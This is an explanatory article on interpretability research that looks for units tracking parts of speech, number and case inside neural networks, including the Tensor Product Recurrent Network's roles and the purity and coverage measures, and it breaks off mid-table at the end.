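# Finding part-of-speech and grammatical-category units inside neural networks

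## Word classes, grammatical features and units

A neural network that processes text represents each word as a long list of numbers, which it recomputes at each layer. Most of these numbers, taken one at a time, follow no pattern that a person would recognise, but a few follow grammatical categories. One may be high almost only on determiners such as "the" and "a", another mostly on verbs and adjectives, and another on plurals. This happens even in networks that were never given grammatical labels.

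Researchers tend to name such a number after the words that raise it, such as "determiner unit" or "plural unit". Whether the name fits depends partly on the network and partly on grammar, because the boundaries of a class like "determiner" are less clear than school lessons suggest.

### A sentence, word by word

The sentence "The tall girl reads the books" is enough to introduce most of the grammar.

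| Token | Word class | Number |
|---|---|---|
| The | determiner | none |
| tall | adjective | none |
| girl | noun | singular |
| reads | verb | singular |
| the | determiner | none |
| books | noun | plural |

The sentence has six tokens (occurrences of words) but five types (distinct words), because "the" occurs twice, ignoring capitalization. Many networks also split rarer words into pieces and compute numbers for each piece, so researchers have to match the pieces to words. In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, a study of the language model LLaMA-3-8B, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) used the leftmost piece of each word because averaging over the pieces might have diluted the signal they were looking for.

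A word class, or part of speech, is a set of words that behave alike grammatically. A word's meaning is only a rough guide to its class. In the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) define the classes by the words that appear around their members and the endings those members take. "Girl" is a noun because it can follow a determiner and has a plural in -s. Determiners modify a noun and help specify what it refers to. They include the articles "the", "a" and "an", pointing words such as "this", and words of quantity such as "all" and "no".

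Determiners form a closed class, whose membership is small and nearly fixed. Nouns and verbs form open classes, which keep gaining members ("iPhone", "to fax"). GUM is a collection of English texts from many genres with a grammatical label on every word. For one release of GUM, Universal Dependencies' *Treebank Statistics* lists 17,332 determiner tokens, 8% of the text, belonging to only 29 types. The three articles make up about 83% of these tokens. For nouns in another release, Universal Dependencies lists 31,571 tokens and 6,628 types. A unit that recognised only the spellings "the", "a" and "an" would therefore respond to roughly five in six determiners, but no list that short could account for a unit that responds to most nouns.

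Some groupings found inside networks match no single word class. In semantics, a predicate is a word that expresses a property of a thing or a relation between things. Both "tall" and "reads" in the example are predicates, and a logician would write them the same way, as tall(girl) and reads(girl, books), even though the English adjective comes before its noun and the verb after it. *Question-Answering with Grammatically-Interpretable Representations* (Palangi, Smolensky and colleagues, 2017) uses "predicate" in this sense to describe one unit that responds to both verbs and adjectives. Jurafsky and Martin note that Korean also groups the two, with the counterparts of English adjectives acting as a subclass of verbs, so that the word for "beautiful" behaves like a verb meaning "to be beautiful". Standard tag sets have no tag for predicates, so anyone who tests for them has to pool the verb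 and adjective tags. This pool misses nouns used as predicates, such as "doctor" in "she is a doctor".

Number, the distinction between singular and plural, is a grammatical feature. It divides words within a class and applies to more than one class. In GUM, the Universal Dependencies annotation marks number on 80,329 tokens, 38% of the text. Fewer than half of these are common nouns. Most of the others are pronouns, proper nouns, verbs and auxiliaries, and 1,315 are determiners such as "these". In the example sentence, "books" and "reads" both end in -s, but the ending marks the plural on the noun and the singular on the verb, so a unit that responds to both words is probably detecting the spelling rather than the plural.

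### Where the labels come from

To compare a unit with a word class, a researcher needs a text in which every token already carries its class. Treebanks are the main source: they are corpora with the grammar of every sentence marked up. Universal Dependencies is a project in which more than 600 contributors produce treebanks for many languages under one scheme. Its release of November 2025 held 339 treebanks in 186 languages, according to Universal Dependencies' *Download UD treebanks*. The next release, in May 2026, ran to about 37.4 million tokens, a size given by Zeman (2026), in *Universal Dependencies 2.18*. The scheme has 17 tags, which Universal Dependencies' *Universal POS tags* sorts into three groups:

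| Group | Tags |
|---|---|
| Open classes | adjective, adverb, interjection, noun, proper noun, verb |
| Closed classes | adposition ("in"), auxiliary ("can"), coordinating conjunction ("and"), determiner, numeral, particle ("not"), pronoun, subordinating conjunction ("because") |
| Other | punctuation, symbol, and X for anything that fits nowhere else |

Universal Dependencies records number and other features in fields separate from the part-of-speech tag. The Penn Treebank's older set of 36 English tags builds some features into the tag itself, with separate tags for singular and plural nouns. A unit that responds only to plural nouns thus matches one Penn tag exactly but covers only some of the words that Universal Dependencies tags as nouns.

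The labels are produced in different ways. Universal Dependencies includes a Bavarian treebank annotated by hand, a Dutch one converted by a program from an earlier annotation, and one of Czech poetry parsed by a program and then corrected by people. Some boundaries between classes are a matter of convention. The line between determiners and pronouns is not always clear, according to Universal Dependencies' *DET*, and the guidelines allow a dictionary to settle it in advance by listing a word under the class it usually behaves like, so the label there is partly a list of words. Palangi and colleagues count "its" as a determiner, while Jurafsky and Martin put it with the possessive pronouns. A unit that responds to "the", "a" and "its" therefore looks more like a pure determiner unit under the first convention than under the second.

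Part-of-speech tags apply to tokens rather than word types because many words belong to more than one class. "Book" is a verb in "book that flight" and a noun in "hand me that book". In the two English corpora that Jurafsky and Martin tabulate, only 14 to 15% of word types take more than one tag, but these are common words and account for 55 to 67% of the tokens. The word "that" is an extreme case. Universal Dependencies lists it in the GUM corpus 233 times as a determiner, 1,135 times as a pronoun, 882 times as a subordinating conjunction and 19 times as an adverb. Such words are useful for testing units, since a determiner unit should have a high activation on "that" in "that flight" and a low one in "I thought that she had left".

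For texts outside the treebanks, researchers use an automatic tagger, a program that learns from labelled text and then assigns a tag to every token of new text. Taggers are about 97% accurate on English, which Jurafsky and Martin say is about as accurate as people are. But a program that ignores context and gives each word its most frequent tag in the training text already gets about 92% right. Much of what looks like knowledge of word classes, whether in a tagger or inside a network, could therefore be a memorised list of words and their tags.

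A tagger's errors can also be systematic, so when a unit and a tag disagree, the tag may be wrong. The Stanford tagger, which Palangi and colleagues used, wrongly tagged "Who" as a question word in all 167 of its occurrences in the proper name "Doctor Who".

### What can count as a unit

A token's activations are the numbers that a network computes for it. One layer of LLaMA-3-8B produces 4,096 of them per token. After the earliest stage of processing, activations depend on the surrounding words as well as the token itself, so "that" can have different activations in different sentences.

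A unit is any part of a network that gives one number per token. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, go further and admit any function that takes the network's input to a single number, including weighted sums of many neurons. Four kinds of unit matter most in the search for grammar:

- A neuron is one position in the list of numbers that some component of the network puts out.
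- A role's attention weight comes from networks such as the Tensor Product Recurrent Network of Palangi and colleagues, which encodes each word as some content (the filler) in a structural slot (the role); the weight measures how strongly the network assigns the word to one role.
- A sparse autoencoder latent is one entry in the code that a second, separately trained network computes from the first network's activations, a code much longer than the original list but with nearly all its entries at zero.
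- A router's score comes from mixture-of-experts models, which contain many alternative sub-networks, called experts, and a router that scores the experts for each token and sends the token to a few of them.

Researchers often use these terms more loosely. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, a survey by Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), notes that "neuron", "feature", "expert" and "unit" can all refer to a single dimension of a component's output, so an "expert" in some papers is a neuron.

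Since activations are graded and classes are not, researchers usually set a threshold. Writing a(t) for the unit's activation on token t and θ for the threshold, the token selects the unit when

a(t) > θ.

The right threshold depends on the kind of unit. Bondielli and colleagues use zero for sparse autoencoder latents, which is a natural choice because a latent is zero on most tokens. A role's attention weight is rarely exactly zero, and Palangi and colleagues set a separate threshold for each role.

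### Counting and probing

The simplest way to study a unit is to run the network over a tagged text and count how often the unit activates on each tag. Sajjad and colleagues call such methods corpus-based and describe two directions of search. A researcher can start from a unit and inspect the tokens that activate it most, or start from a class and rank all the units by how well their activations match it. Neither direction involves training a classifier. If a unit's activation is high on determiners and low elsewhere, the network computes that activation without using the researcher's labels. However, a search through thousands of units will turn up some that match a class well on one text by chance, so Oikarinen and colleagues insist on testing a description on data that wasn't used to produce it.

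A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict a label from activations. In the common linear version, a probe for determiners computes a score from all n activations of a token,

score(t) = w₁a₁(t) + w₂a₂(t) + … + wₙaₙ(t) + b,

and training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the score is high on determiners and low on everything else. Large weights then point to the units that contribute most. The advantage over counting is that a probe can pool weak evidence from many units, none of which would stand out in a tally of its own.

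A successful probe is weaker evidence for a determiner unit than it may look, because the probe learns from the labels. If the activations identify each word well enough, the probe can memorise that "the", "this" and "every" are determiners, one word at a time, even if nothing in the network groups them. Sajjad and colleagues list such memorising among the pitfalls of the method. Bondielli and colleagues stress that a high score also leaves open how the network organises the information, which could sit in one unit or be spread over hundreds.

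### What the name of a unit claims

Suppose a unit activates at 0.9 on both tokens of "the" in the example sentence and below 0.1 on the other four words. A threshold of 0.5 then selects exactly the two tokens of "the", which are also the sentence's only determiners and its only three-letter words.

More text rules out some of these rivals, provided the observer checks both the text that activates the unit and the text that fits the label. Oikarinen and colleagues give a toy example from vision, in which a neuron that is active on pets is tested on two pictures of dogs and one each of a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. An observer who looked only at the three pictures that activate the neuron could call it an animal neuron, since they all show animals. Looking only at the dog pictures could suggest a dog neuron, because both activate it. The observer can single out "pet" only by comparing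 all the activations with all the labels. For a supposed determiner unit, "the" is too narrow a label, and "function word" is too wide because it also covers "of" and "and".

A researcher can begin to test whether a unit is a determiner unit by measuring two proportions in a tagged text: the share of determiners that select the unit, and the share of tokens selecting it that are determiners. But articles are so frequent that a unit responding only to them would score well on both. Rarer determiners, and words like "that" which are only sometimes determiners, are better tests. Even if a unit's activation tracks determiners closely in these cases, later layers might not use it. To find out, a researcher has to intervene on the unit, for instance by switching it off, and see what the network then does worse.

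## A network that assigns every word a role

In most networks, researchers looking for a unit that tracks a word class have to search thousands of candidates. *Deep Learning of Grammatically-Interpretable Representations Through Question-Answering* (Palangi, Smolensky and colleagues, 2017) describes a network with only 20. For every word, this Tensor Product Recurrent Network computes an attention weight for each of 20 abstract slots called roles, and its training favours weights that single out one role per word. The roles have no meaning at the start. The researchers trained the network to answer questions about Wikipedia articles, then checked which words had ended up in which role. One role took mostly determiners and another mostly verbs and adjectives, while a third had different weights for the singular and plural forms of a noun. Palangi and colleagues published a later version in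 the 2018 proceedings of the AAAI artificial intelligence conference.

### Fillers and roles

Adding up word vectors (lists of numbers) represents a sentence poorly because the sum ignores word order. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" get the same result, an example from *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026). As a remedy, Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, proposed describing a structure as a set of roles, each with a filler. In the string "aba", the letter a fills the role of first element, b fills the second and a fills the third. Each filler and each role has its own vector. Binding a filler to a role means multiplying every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector. The resulting table of products is called the tensor product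 or outer product, and the sum of these tables represents the whole string.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the vectors are (1, 2) for "cats", (3, 1) for "dogs", (1, 0) for the subject role and (0, 1) for the object role. Leaving out the verb, and using a semicolon to start a new row, the two sentences come out as

cats ⊗ subject + dogs ⊗ object = [1 0; 2 0] + [0 3; 0 1] = [1 3; 2 1]

dogs ⊗ subject + cats ⊗ object = [3 0; 1 0] + [0 1; 0 2] = [3 1; 1 2]

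Plain addition would give (4, 3) both times. The fillers are also easy to recover, since the first column of each result is the subject. With less simple role vectors, the columns mix the fillers. McCoy and colleagues note that they can still be recovered exactly if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that no role's vector is a weighted sum of the others.

In Smolensky's scheme a person chooses the roles, such as positions in a string. He considered the objection that a network could learn its own way of representing language, but answered that the learning methods of 1990 did not seem powerful enough. The Tensor Product Recurrent Network is a compromise. It is built to give every word a filler and a role, but it learns what the fillers and roles stand for during training. Later work examined networks without this built-in format. *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*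 (McCoy, Linzen and colleagues, 2018) reports close matches to Smolensky's scheme in ordinary recurrent networks that reproduce strings of digits, and McCoy and colleagues also found close matches in seven large language models.

### From a word to its encoding

Palangi and colleagues started from BiDAF, a six-layer question-answering network that Seo, Kembhavi and colleagues introduced in *Bi-Directional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension* (2016). The first two layers turn each word into numbers, one from its spelling and the other from a ready-made list of word vectors. The third adds context from the surrounding words. The fourth compares the passage with the question, the fifth processes the passage again using that comparison, and the sixth picks the first and last words of the answer.

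Only the third layer changed. In BiDAF it consists of two LSTMs, a common kind of recurrent network, which reads one word at a time and carries information forward from each word to the next. One LSTM reads left to right and the other right to left. The replacement also has one half for each direction, and each half treats every word in the same way:

1. It computes two sets of attention weights, using the encoding of the previous word as context. The first set, α, has 100 weights, one for each of 100 symbols. The symbols are the fillers. The second set, ρ, has 20 weights, one for each role.
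2. It forms a weighted sum of the symbols' vectors and another of the roles' vectors. Each of these vectors has ten numbers, which the network learns.
3. It binds the two sums with an outer product, and passes the result both to the later layers and to the computation for the next word.

If the columns of the matrix S are the 100 symbol vectors and the columns of R are the 20 role vectors, the second step is

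s = α₁s₁ + α₂s₂ + … + α₁₀₀s₁₀₀ = Sα

r = ρ₁r₁ + ρ₂r₂ + … + ρ₂₀r₂₀ = Rρ

and the third is

v = s rᵀ = (Sα)(Rρ)ᵀ = S(αρᵀ)Rᵀ = S B Rᵀ.

The matrix B = αρᵀ has 100 × 20 = 2,000 entries. The entry in row j and column k is α_j times ρ_k, the strength with which the network binds symbol j to role k for this word. S and R are the same for every word, so only B varies between words. If one symbol and one role had weight 1 and all the others had weight 0, v would be exactly the tensor product of that symbol's vector and that role's vector. Smolensky's original scheme adds up the bindings of a whole structure, but here each word has its own encoding, which contains approximately one binding.

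Each role weight is easy to read on its own. The encoding v is harder to read because every role can affect all 100 of its numbers. Palangi and colleagues designed the network so that individual neurons would show a word's role and symbol, even though the encoding mixes the two.

The later layers receive only v. Because ρ has 20 numbers and r has ten, many different settings of the 20 weights produce the same r, and no later computation can separate them. A clear grammatical difference in the weights may therefore be faint or absent in the encoding. How much of the difference remains depends on the directions of the learned role vectors.

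### The push towards a single role

Nothing in these equations stops a word from spreading its attention over all 20 roles. To discourage this, Palangi and colleagues added a penalty to the training objective, called quantization because it pushes continuous values towards discrete ones. For a set of attention weights a, the penalty is

Q(a) = Σᵢ aᵢ²(1 − aᵢ)² + (Σᵢ aᵢ² − 1)².

The total penalty for a word is Q(α) + Q(ρ). Two weights are enough to see how it works:

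| Weights | First term | Second term | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) or (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.016 | 0.032 | 0.049 |
| (0.71, 0.71) | 0.086 | about 0 | 0.086 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Both terms are sums of squares, so neither can be negative, and Q is zero only when both are zero. The first term is zero only if every weight is exactly 0 or 1, which leaves the four corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The second is zero only if the squares of the weights add up to 1, which rules out (0, 0) and (1, 1). Each minimum is therefore one-hot, with one weight at 1 and the other at 0. The same argument with 20 weights gives 20 minima, one for each role.

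The penalty is weak because Palangi and colleagues multiplied it by 0.00001. A word with its role attention split (0.5, 0.5) between two roles adds less than four millionths to the objective. The penalty also acts only during training. Nothing forces a choice when the finished question-answering network reads a sentence, so a word can finish with its attention spread over several roles. By contrast, Cho and Smolensky's model of human sentence processing, in *Bifurcation analysis of a Gradient Symbolic Computation model of incremental processing*, uses the same two terms, but their strength grows while it processes a sentence, until it has to settle on one structure.

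### Training on questions and answers

The training data came from SQuAD, a collection of more than 100,000 questions. Rajpurkar and colleagues describe in *SQuAD* (2016) how they took paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles and paid crowdworkers to write up to five questions on each, in their own words, and to highlight the answers. The network receives the paragraph and the question, and has to point to the answer's first and last word. If p(start) and p(end) are the probabilities it gives to the correct two positions, the training loss in BiDAF is

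L = −(1/N) Σ [log p(start) + log p(end)],

summed over the N training questions. The Tensor Product Recurrent Network has a standard loss of this kind plus the penalty. Neither part involves a grammatical label, so a role that follows determiners does so without anyone having told the network what a determiner is.

However, some of the network's knowledge of English came from outside these questions. It kept BiDAF's GloVe word vectors, which were learned from a separate body of text and tend to be similar for words that occur in similar contexts. Words of the same class often share contexts, so some of the grouping may already have been present in the input. The network also receives information about each word's spelling, so it can detect an ending such as -s directly.

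The table compares the two networks on SQuAD. Exact match is the percentage of answers that fully match one written by a person, and F1 gives partial credit for overlap.

| Network | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor Product Recurrent Network | 65.34 | 74.86 |
| BiDAF | 68.0 | 77.3 |

Replacing the original layer with the role layer thus lowered scores by between two and three points, although Palangi and colleagues kept settings that Seo and colleagues had tuned for the original layer. By comparison, removing BiDAF's spelling layer lowered its exact-match score by 2.7 points in a test by Seo and colleagues. Based on their result, Palangi and colleagues assume that the network learned appropriate representations of its input. That is reasonable for the network as a whole, but the result is weaker evidence for the roles, because the fifth layer still contains LSTMs that combine information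 from neighbouring words and could make up for a poor third layer. Testing a version without the third layer would have shown how much the symbols and roles contribute.

### When a token selects a role

Before applying a threshold, Palangi and colleagues divide a token's role attention by its L2 norm, the square root of the sum of its squared weights:

ρ̂ = ρ / √(ρ₁² + ρ₂² + … + ρ₂₀²).

A token then selects role k when

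ρ̂ₖ > θₖ,

where θₖ is the role's own threshold. If a token has weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 on three roles and zero on the rest, the norm is about 0.64 and the normalised weights are 0.94, 0.31 and 0.16. With a threshold of 0.65 the token selects only the first role, but with a threshold of 0.25 it would select the second as well.

The paper's thresholds differ a great deal between roles. Role 9, the determiner role, has a threshold of 0.65, so a large part of a token's attention must be on that role to exceed it. Role 10, the plural role, has a threshold of 0.25, which is barely more than the 0.22 or so that each role would get if the token's attention were spread evenly over all 20. Because the squares of a token's attention values add up to 1 after normalisation, at most two roles can be above 0.65 for the same token, while as many as 15 can be above 0.25.

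Palangi and colleagues applied the rule to the questions, not the paragraphs, and to the left-to-right half of the layer. That half computes a word's role before it reads the next word, so it could give "that" different roles in "that flight" and "that she had left" only if the preceding words also differed.

### Role 9: determiners

The words that select role 9 most often, with the percentage of each word's tokens that do so, are:

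| Word | Tokens selecting role 9 |
|---|---|
| the | 76% |
| an | 52% |
| a | 46% |
| its | 36% |
| of | 8% |
| Century | 3% |

The researchers count all of the top four as determiners. Determiners make up 96% of the tokens with more than 0.65 on role 9 (the role's purity), and 70% of the tokens of "a", "an" and "the" select the role (its coverage of the articles).

Palangi and colleagues do not report what share of all question tokens are determiners. In the GUM corpus, the share is 8%. If it is roughly similar in the questions, a purity of 0.96 is about twelve times what a unit firing at random would achieve, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

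"The" must make up roughly three quarters to four fifths of the article tokens for shares of 76%, 52% and 46% to average out at 70%. A unit that responded to 76% of the tokens of "the" and to nothing else would therefore select about 60% of the articles, with perfect purity. Role 9 is more than a unit for "the", because the network also assigns it to "an", "a" and "its" far more often than to "of". "Of" is a useful comparison because it is also a short and very common function word. But this evidence covers only three words besides "the", and there are no figures for "this", "every" or "no".

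The purity of 0.96 counts every determiner, including "its", while the coverage of 0.70 counts only the three articles. Coverage of all determiners would probably be lower. About 83% of the determiners in GUM are articles. With that mixture, coverage would be about 0.58 if the network never assigned role 9 to any other determiner, and about 0.64 if it assigned role 9 to all the others as often as it does to "its".

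A quarter of the tokens of "the" do not select role 9. Palangi and colleagues say that role 9 need not be the only role for determiners, so other roles may take these tokens. Normalisation could explain how, because a token with 0.8 on one role can have at most 0.6 on any other. A "the" with 0.8 on another role would therefore miss the 0.65 threshold for role 9, even if role 9 had nearly all of its remaining attention.

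### Role 17: verbs and adjectives

Palangi and colleagues interpret role 17 as a predicate role, and 82% of the tokens assigned to it are verbs or adjectives. English puts verbs and adjectives on opposite sides of the noun, so a role that includes both would reflect meaning more than word order.

That reading requires a fair number of both verbs and adjectives to select the role, and the 82% figure does not separate them. If 80 of every 100 selecting tokens were verbs and only two were adjectives, the figure would be the same, but "verb role" would be the better name. The base rate also matters more here than for role 9, since verbs and adjectives together are more common than determiners. A purity of 0.82 is impressive if they make up a fifth of the tokens in the questions, and much less so if they make up half.

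The network assigns role 17 to only 4% of verb tokens, and there is no figure for adjectives. Palangi and colleagues point out that predicates, unlike determiners, are a large, open class, and that the role covers only a small fraction of them. The size of the class doesn't explain which verbs get the role. They could be particular verbs, verbs in one position in a question, or main verbs as opposed to auxiliaries. Excluding auxiliaries would lower the figure, because standard English tag sets count "did" and "was" as verbs, and many questions contain one of them. A list of the words assigned role 17, like the one for role 9, would help to decide between these explanations. A token in role 17 is probably a verb or an adjective, but the role misses too many verbs to be useful for finding them.

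### Roles 10 and 6: number and case in pronouns

The evidence for a plural role differs in that it comes from comparisons between chosen words. Every token of "area" has less than 0.25 attention on role 10, and every token of "areas" has more. Palangi and colleagues also compare four pronouns, and they use the same four for role 6, which they interpret as marking subjects rather than objects. For role 6, they count the tokens with "high" attention, defined as above 0.52 for "he" and "him" and above 0.18 for "they" and "them".

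| Pronoun | Number | Function | Role 10: mean attention | Role 6: tokens with high attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| he | singular | subject | 0.1 | 111 of 124 |
| him | singular | object | 0.1 | 1 of 27 |
| they | plural | subject | 0.4 | 77 of 77 |
| them | plural | object | 0.6 | 0 of 34 |

The complete separation of "area" from "areas" is weaker evidence than it looks. Tokens of one word share the same spelling and GloVe vector, so many roles are likely to differ in level between any two words, and some threshold will then separate them. The researchers also had 20 roles in which to find one that separated the two words. Since "areas" ends in -s, a role that responded to the ending would give the same result.

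The pronouns help with both problems. "They" and "them" are plural without an -s, and they are on the same side as "areas". Still, there are only three comparisons. If each role ranked the words in each pair at random, one role in eight would put "areas" above "area", "they" above "he" and "them" above "him", which is two or three of the 20 roles. The gaps for role 10 are wide, which makes luck a less likely explanation, but testing other noun pairs would give much better evidence. Palangi and colleagues remark that one has to look at particular words to see the difference between singular and plural. This suggests that attention to role 10 depends on the word as well as on its number, in which case a single threshold would not pick out the plurals in a text. They report no purity or coverage for the role.

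Role 6 has the larger counts and a sharper division, with 188 of 201 subject pronouns above their baselines but only one of 61 object pronouns. However, "he" and "him" have different spellings, so a network that merely treated them as two separate words could produce the same numbers. "It", "you" and ordinary nouns would be a better test, because they have the same form as subject and as object.

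The two pairs of pronouns also have different baselines, which makes role 6 harder to interpret. A "they" with 0.2 on role 6 counts as high, although an even spread of attention would give each role 0.22, while a "he" with 0.5 does not. The level of role 6 therefore indicates a subject only when compared with what is normal for that pair of pronouns.

The two roles are stronger evidence together than either is alone. Role 10 groups "he" with "him" and "they" with "them", while role 6 groups "he" with "they" and "him" with "them". These groupings match the two ways grammar divides the four words, by number and by case. A role that responded to only one pronoun would not produce either grouping.

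### Role 1: question phrases

Role 1 covers multi-word sequences such as "how many teams", "what kind of buildings" and "what honorary title". Palangi and colleagues call these wh-restrictor phrases, meaning a question word together with a property that the answer must have. The role is useful for the task because the answer to "how many teams" must be a number and the answer to "what honorary title" must be a title.

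The boundaries of role 1 are rough. Other stretches in the role include "what was the American" and "which logo was", neither of which is a grammatical phrase. The researchers describe the role as running from the question word to about the first content word after it. A left-to-right network could produce this pattern without grouping words into phrases, by switching the role on at a question word and off soon afterwards. The examples do not show whether the network follows this simple rule or recognizes phrases. Apart from some counts for "who" in questions about the television series *Doctor Who*, there are no figures for how often role 1 matches a true phrase.

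Role 1 may also explain why some tokens of "the" are missing from role 9. In "what was the American", "the" is a determiner inside a stretch that belongs to role 1. If most of that token's attention goes to role 1, its attention to role 9 cannot reach 0.65. Palangi and colleagues do not test this, but counting the articles inside and outside these stretches separately would be a simple check.

### Grammar among the symbols

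The researchers intended the symbols to represent the meaning of words and the roles to represent their grammar. To interpret the symbols, they assigned each of 120,950 tokens in SQuAD's validation set the symbol most similar to its encoding, then looked at the closest words for each symbol. Some symbols fit this plan. The words closest to symbol 27 include "composer", "mathematician" and "guitarist", and those closest to symbol 6 include names of countries and words for political units.

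Other symbols look more like the roles. The network assigns symbol 11 to forms of the verb "to be", including 93% of the tokens of "is" and all of those of "being". It assigns symbol 20 to 76% of the tokens of "to" and 82% of those of "from", which are both prepositions, and symbol 26 to every token of "what". The training objective didn't require the network to keep meaning in the symbols and grammar in the roles, so the uneven division is unsurprising. Word classes can therefore be found in the symbols as well as in the 20 roles, and a verb missing from role 17 may still have a symbol that identifies it as a verb.

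The interpretations of the symbols are also incomplete. The network assigns symbol 29 to ten of the twelve month names at least some of the time, including every token of "March" and "June", but never to "May" or "September". The words closest to this symbol also include many years, "kilometre" and "slavery". Palangi and colleagues acknowledge that some symbols, such as symbol 2, have no identifiable meaning.

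### The case for approximate matches

None of these roles matches a textbook category exactly, and Palangi and colleagues say they never predicted an exact match. They describe the roles as approximations of grammatical categories, and the penalty as a bias towards choices that are "approximately discrete". They hypothesized that the tokens selecting a given role would form a grammatically related class. This prediction concerns only purity, so several roles can share the determiners, and a role can take only 4% of the verbs, as long as most of the tokens that select it belong together.

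The researchers also expect some agreement between networks and linguists, because linguists have spent years working out the regularities in sentences, and a network that performs well on language has to capture many of the same regularities, whatever its task. Different networks should therefore arrive at similar low-level representations that resemble the categories of grammar. The researchers argue, mostly from the *Doctor Who* questions, that the network is sometimes right when it disagrees with an automatic tagger.

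The argument deals with low coverage well, but its weakness is that "grammatically related" is so broad. The accepted readings include a part of speech, a semantic category, a grammatical feature, a stretch of words and a grammatical function. With so many options and a separate threshold for each role, a researcher could probably find a reading for some roles in a network that had learned very little grammar. Palangi and colleagues offer readings for only a handful of the 20 roles, all from one trained network and from text consisting only of questions. A second training run would show whether a determiner role reappears under another number, and applying the same search to an untrained network would show how many readings arise by chance.

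## Measuring the share of tokens a unit selects and its purity

Palangi and colleagues report that role 9 has a purity of 0.96 and a coverage of 0.70 for articles. A researcher can calculate both measures for any unit by sorting every token of a tagged text into a table with four cells. Most other scores in the literature on units use the same four counts.

### Four counts

An invented text has 10,000 tokens, of which 1,000 are determiners. An invented unit, Unit A, activates above its threshold on 730 tokens, and 700 of those are determiners.

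| | Determiner | Not a determiner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selects Unit A | 700 (hits) | 30 (false alarms) | 730 |
| Does not select it | 300 (misses) | 8,970 | 9,270 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

The proportion of determiners is realistic. Universal Dependencies gives 10% for its English PUD treebank.

Seven figures follow from the table:

- Selection rate = (hits + false alarms) / all tokens = 730 / 10,000 = 0.073
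- Base rate = (hits + misses) / all tokens = 1,000 / 10,000 = 0.10
- Class coverage = P(selected | class) = hits / (hits + misses) = 700 / 1,000 = 0.70
- Purity = P(class | selected) = hits / (hits + false alarms) = 700 / 730 = 0.96
- Lift = purity / base rate = 9.6
- F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses) = 1,400 / 1,730 = 0.81
- Intersection over union = hits / (hits + false alarms + misses) = 700 / 1,030 = 0.68

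Lift is how many times purer a unit is than one that fires at random. F1 is the harmonic mean of purity and coverage, an average that stays low if either is low. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of tokens in the class that the unit selects, divided by the number of tokens that are in the class, selected by the unit, or both. Oikarinen and colleagues show that F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so the two scores always rank units in the same order and reporting one is enough.

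Purity times selection rate equals coverage times base rate, because both products give the hits as a share of all tokens (0.07 here). You can therefore calculate any one of these four figures from the other three. A unit with a selection rate of 0.05 can therefore cover at most half of a class with a base rate of 0.10, even if its purity is 1.

### What one figure leaves out

Two more invented units show how these scores differ. Unit B is active on all 550 tokens of "the" and on nothing else. That number is realistic, since "the" makes up 57% of the determiner tokens in one release of GUM, according to Universal Dependencies. Unit C is active on 100 tokens, including 82 of the text's 2,000 predicates (verbs and adjectives). The figures for units A and C are modeled roughly on those published for roles 9 and 17.

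| | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class | determiners | determiners | predicates |
| Selection rate | 0.073 | 0.055 | 0.010 |
| Base rate | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Purity | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Class coverage | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| Lift | 9.6 | 10 | 4.1 |
| F1 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.08 |
| IoU | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.04 |

Unit B would rank first on purity alone, even though it responds to only one word. A unit active on only three tokens of "the" would have the same perfect purity. Unit C also has fairly high purity, and only its coverage shows that it misses 96% of the predicates.

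Coverage alone is no better, since a unit active on every token covers every class completely. Something close to this happened when Bondielli and colleagues tested groups of sparse autoencoder latents on short made-up sentences. The groups covered 94% of the tokens they were meant to cover, but their purity was only 0.19.

Lift corrects purity for the base rate, but its maximum is one divided by the base rate, so lifts for different classes are hard to compare. The maximum is 10 for the determiners here and 5 for the predicates. For a class that makes up one token in a thousand, a unit with a purity of 0.05 has a lift of 50, even though 19 out of 20 of the tokens it selects are outside the class.

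Accuracy, the share of tokens on which the unit's activity matches the label, is misleading for a rare class. Unit A has an accuracy of 0.967, but a unit that is never active would reach 0.90, because 90% of the tokens are not determiners.

F1 and IoU account for both kinds of error but don't show which is more common. A unit with a purity of 0.70 and a coverage of 0.96 has the same F1 as Unit A, but the two call for different explanations. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) suggests that high purity with low coverage may mean the unit represents something narrower than the label, such as French nouns when the label is French text. Low purity with high coverage suggests that the unit represents something broader or responds to several unrelated things.

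A unit can also have high purity but low coverage because a second unit responds to part of the class in its place. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes a case known as feature absorption, in which a latent for mathematics stays inactive on a text about algebra because a more specific algebra latent is active instead. A search based only on purity would miss this.

Purity also depends on the text. If f is the share of tokens outside the class that select the unit, and b is the base rate, then

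purity = (coverage × b) / (coverage × b + f × (1 − b)).

For Unit A, f is 30 / 9,000, or one in 300. In a text with 8% determiners, its purity would be 0.95, only slightly lower. A unit with the same coverage and f, but for a class that makes up only 1% of the text, would have a purity of 0.68. So two units can be equally good at separating their classes from other tokens and have very different purities.

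### Coverage, word by word

The per-word share is the share of one word type's tokens that select the unit, P(selected | word). The 76% for "the" in role 9 is a figure of this kind. Class coverage is an average of the per-word shares, in which each word counts in proportion to its frequency:

coverage = Σ (tokens of word w in the class / tokens in the class) × share of w.

Because the average is weighted, very different units can have the same coverage. Here are two ways in which Unit A could reach its 700 determiners:

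| Word | Tokens | Uneven version | Even version |
|---|---|---|---|
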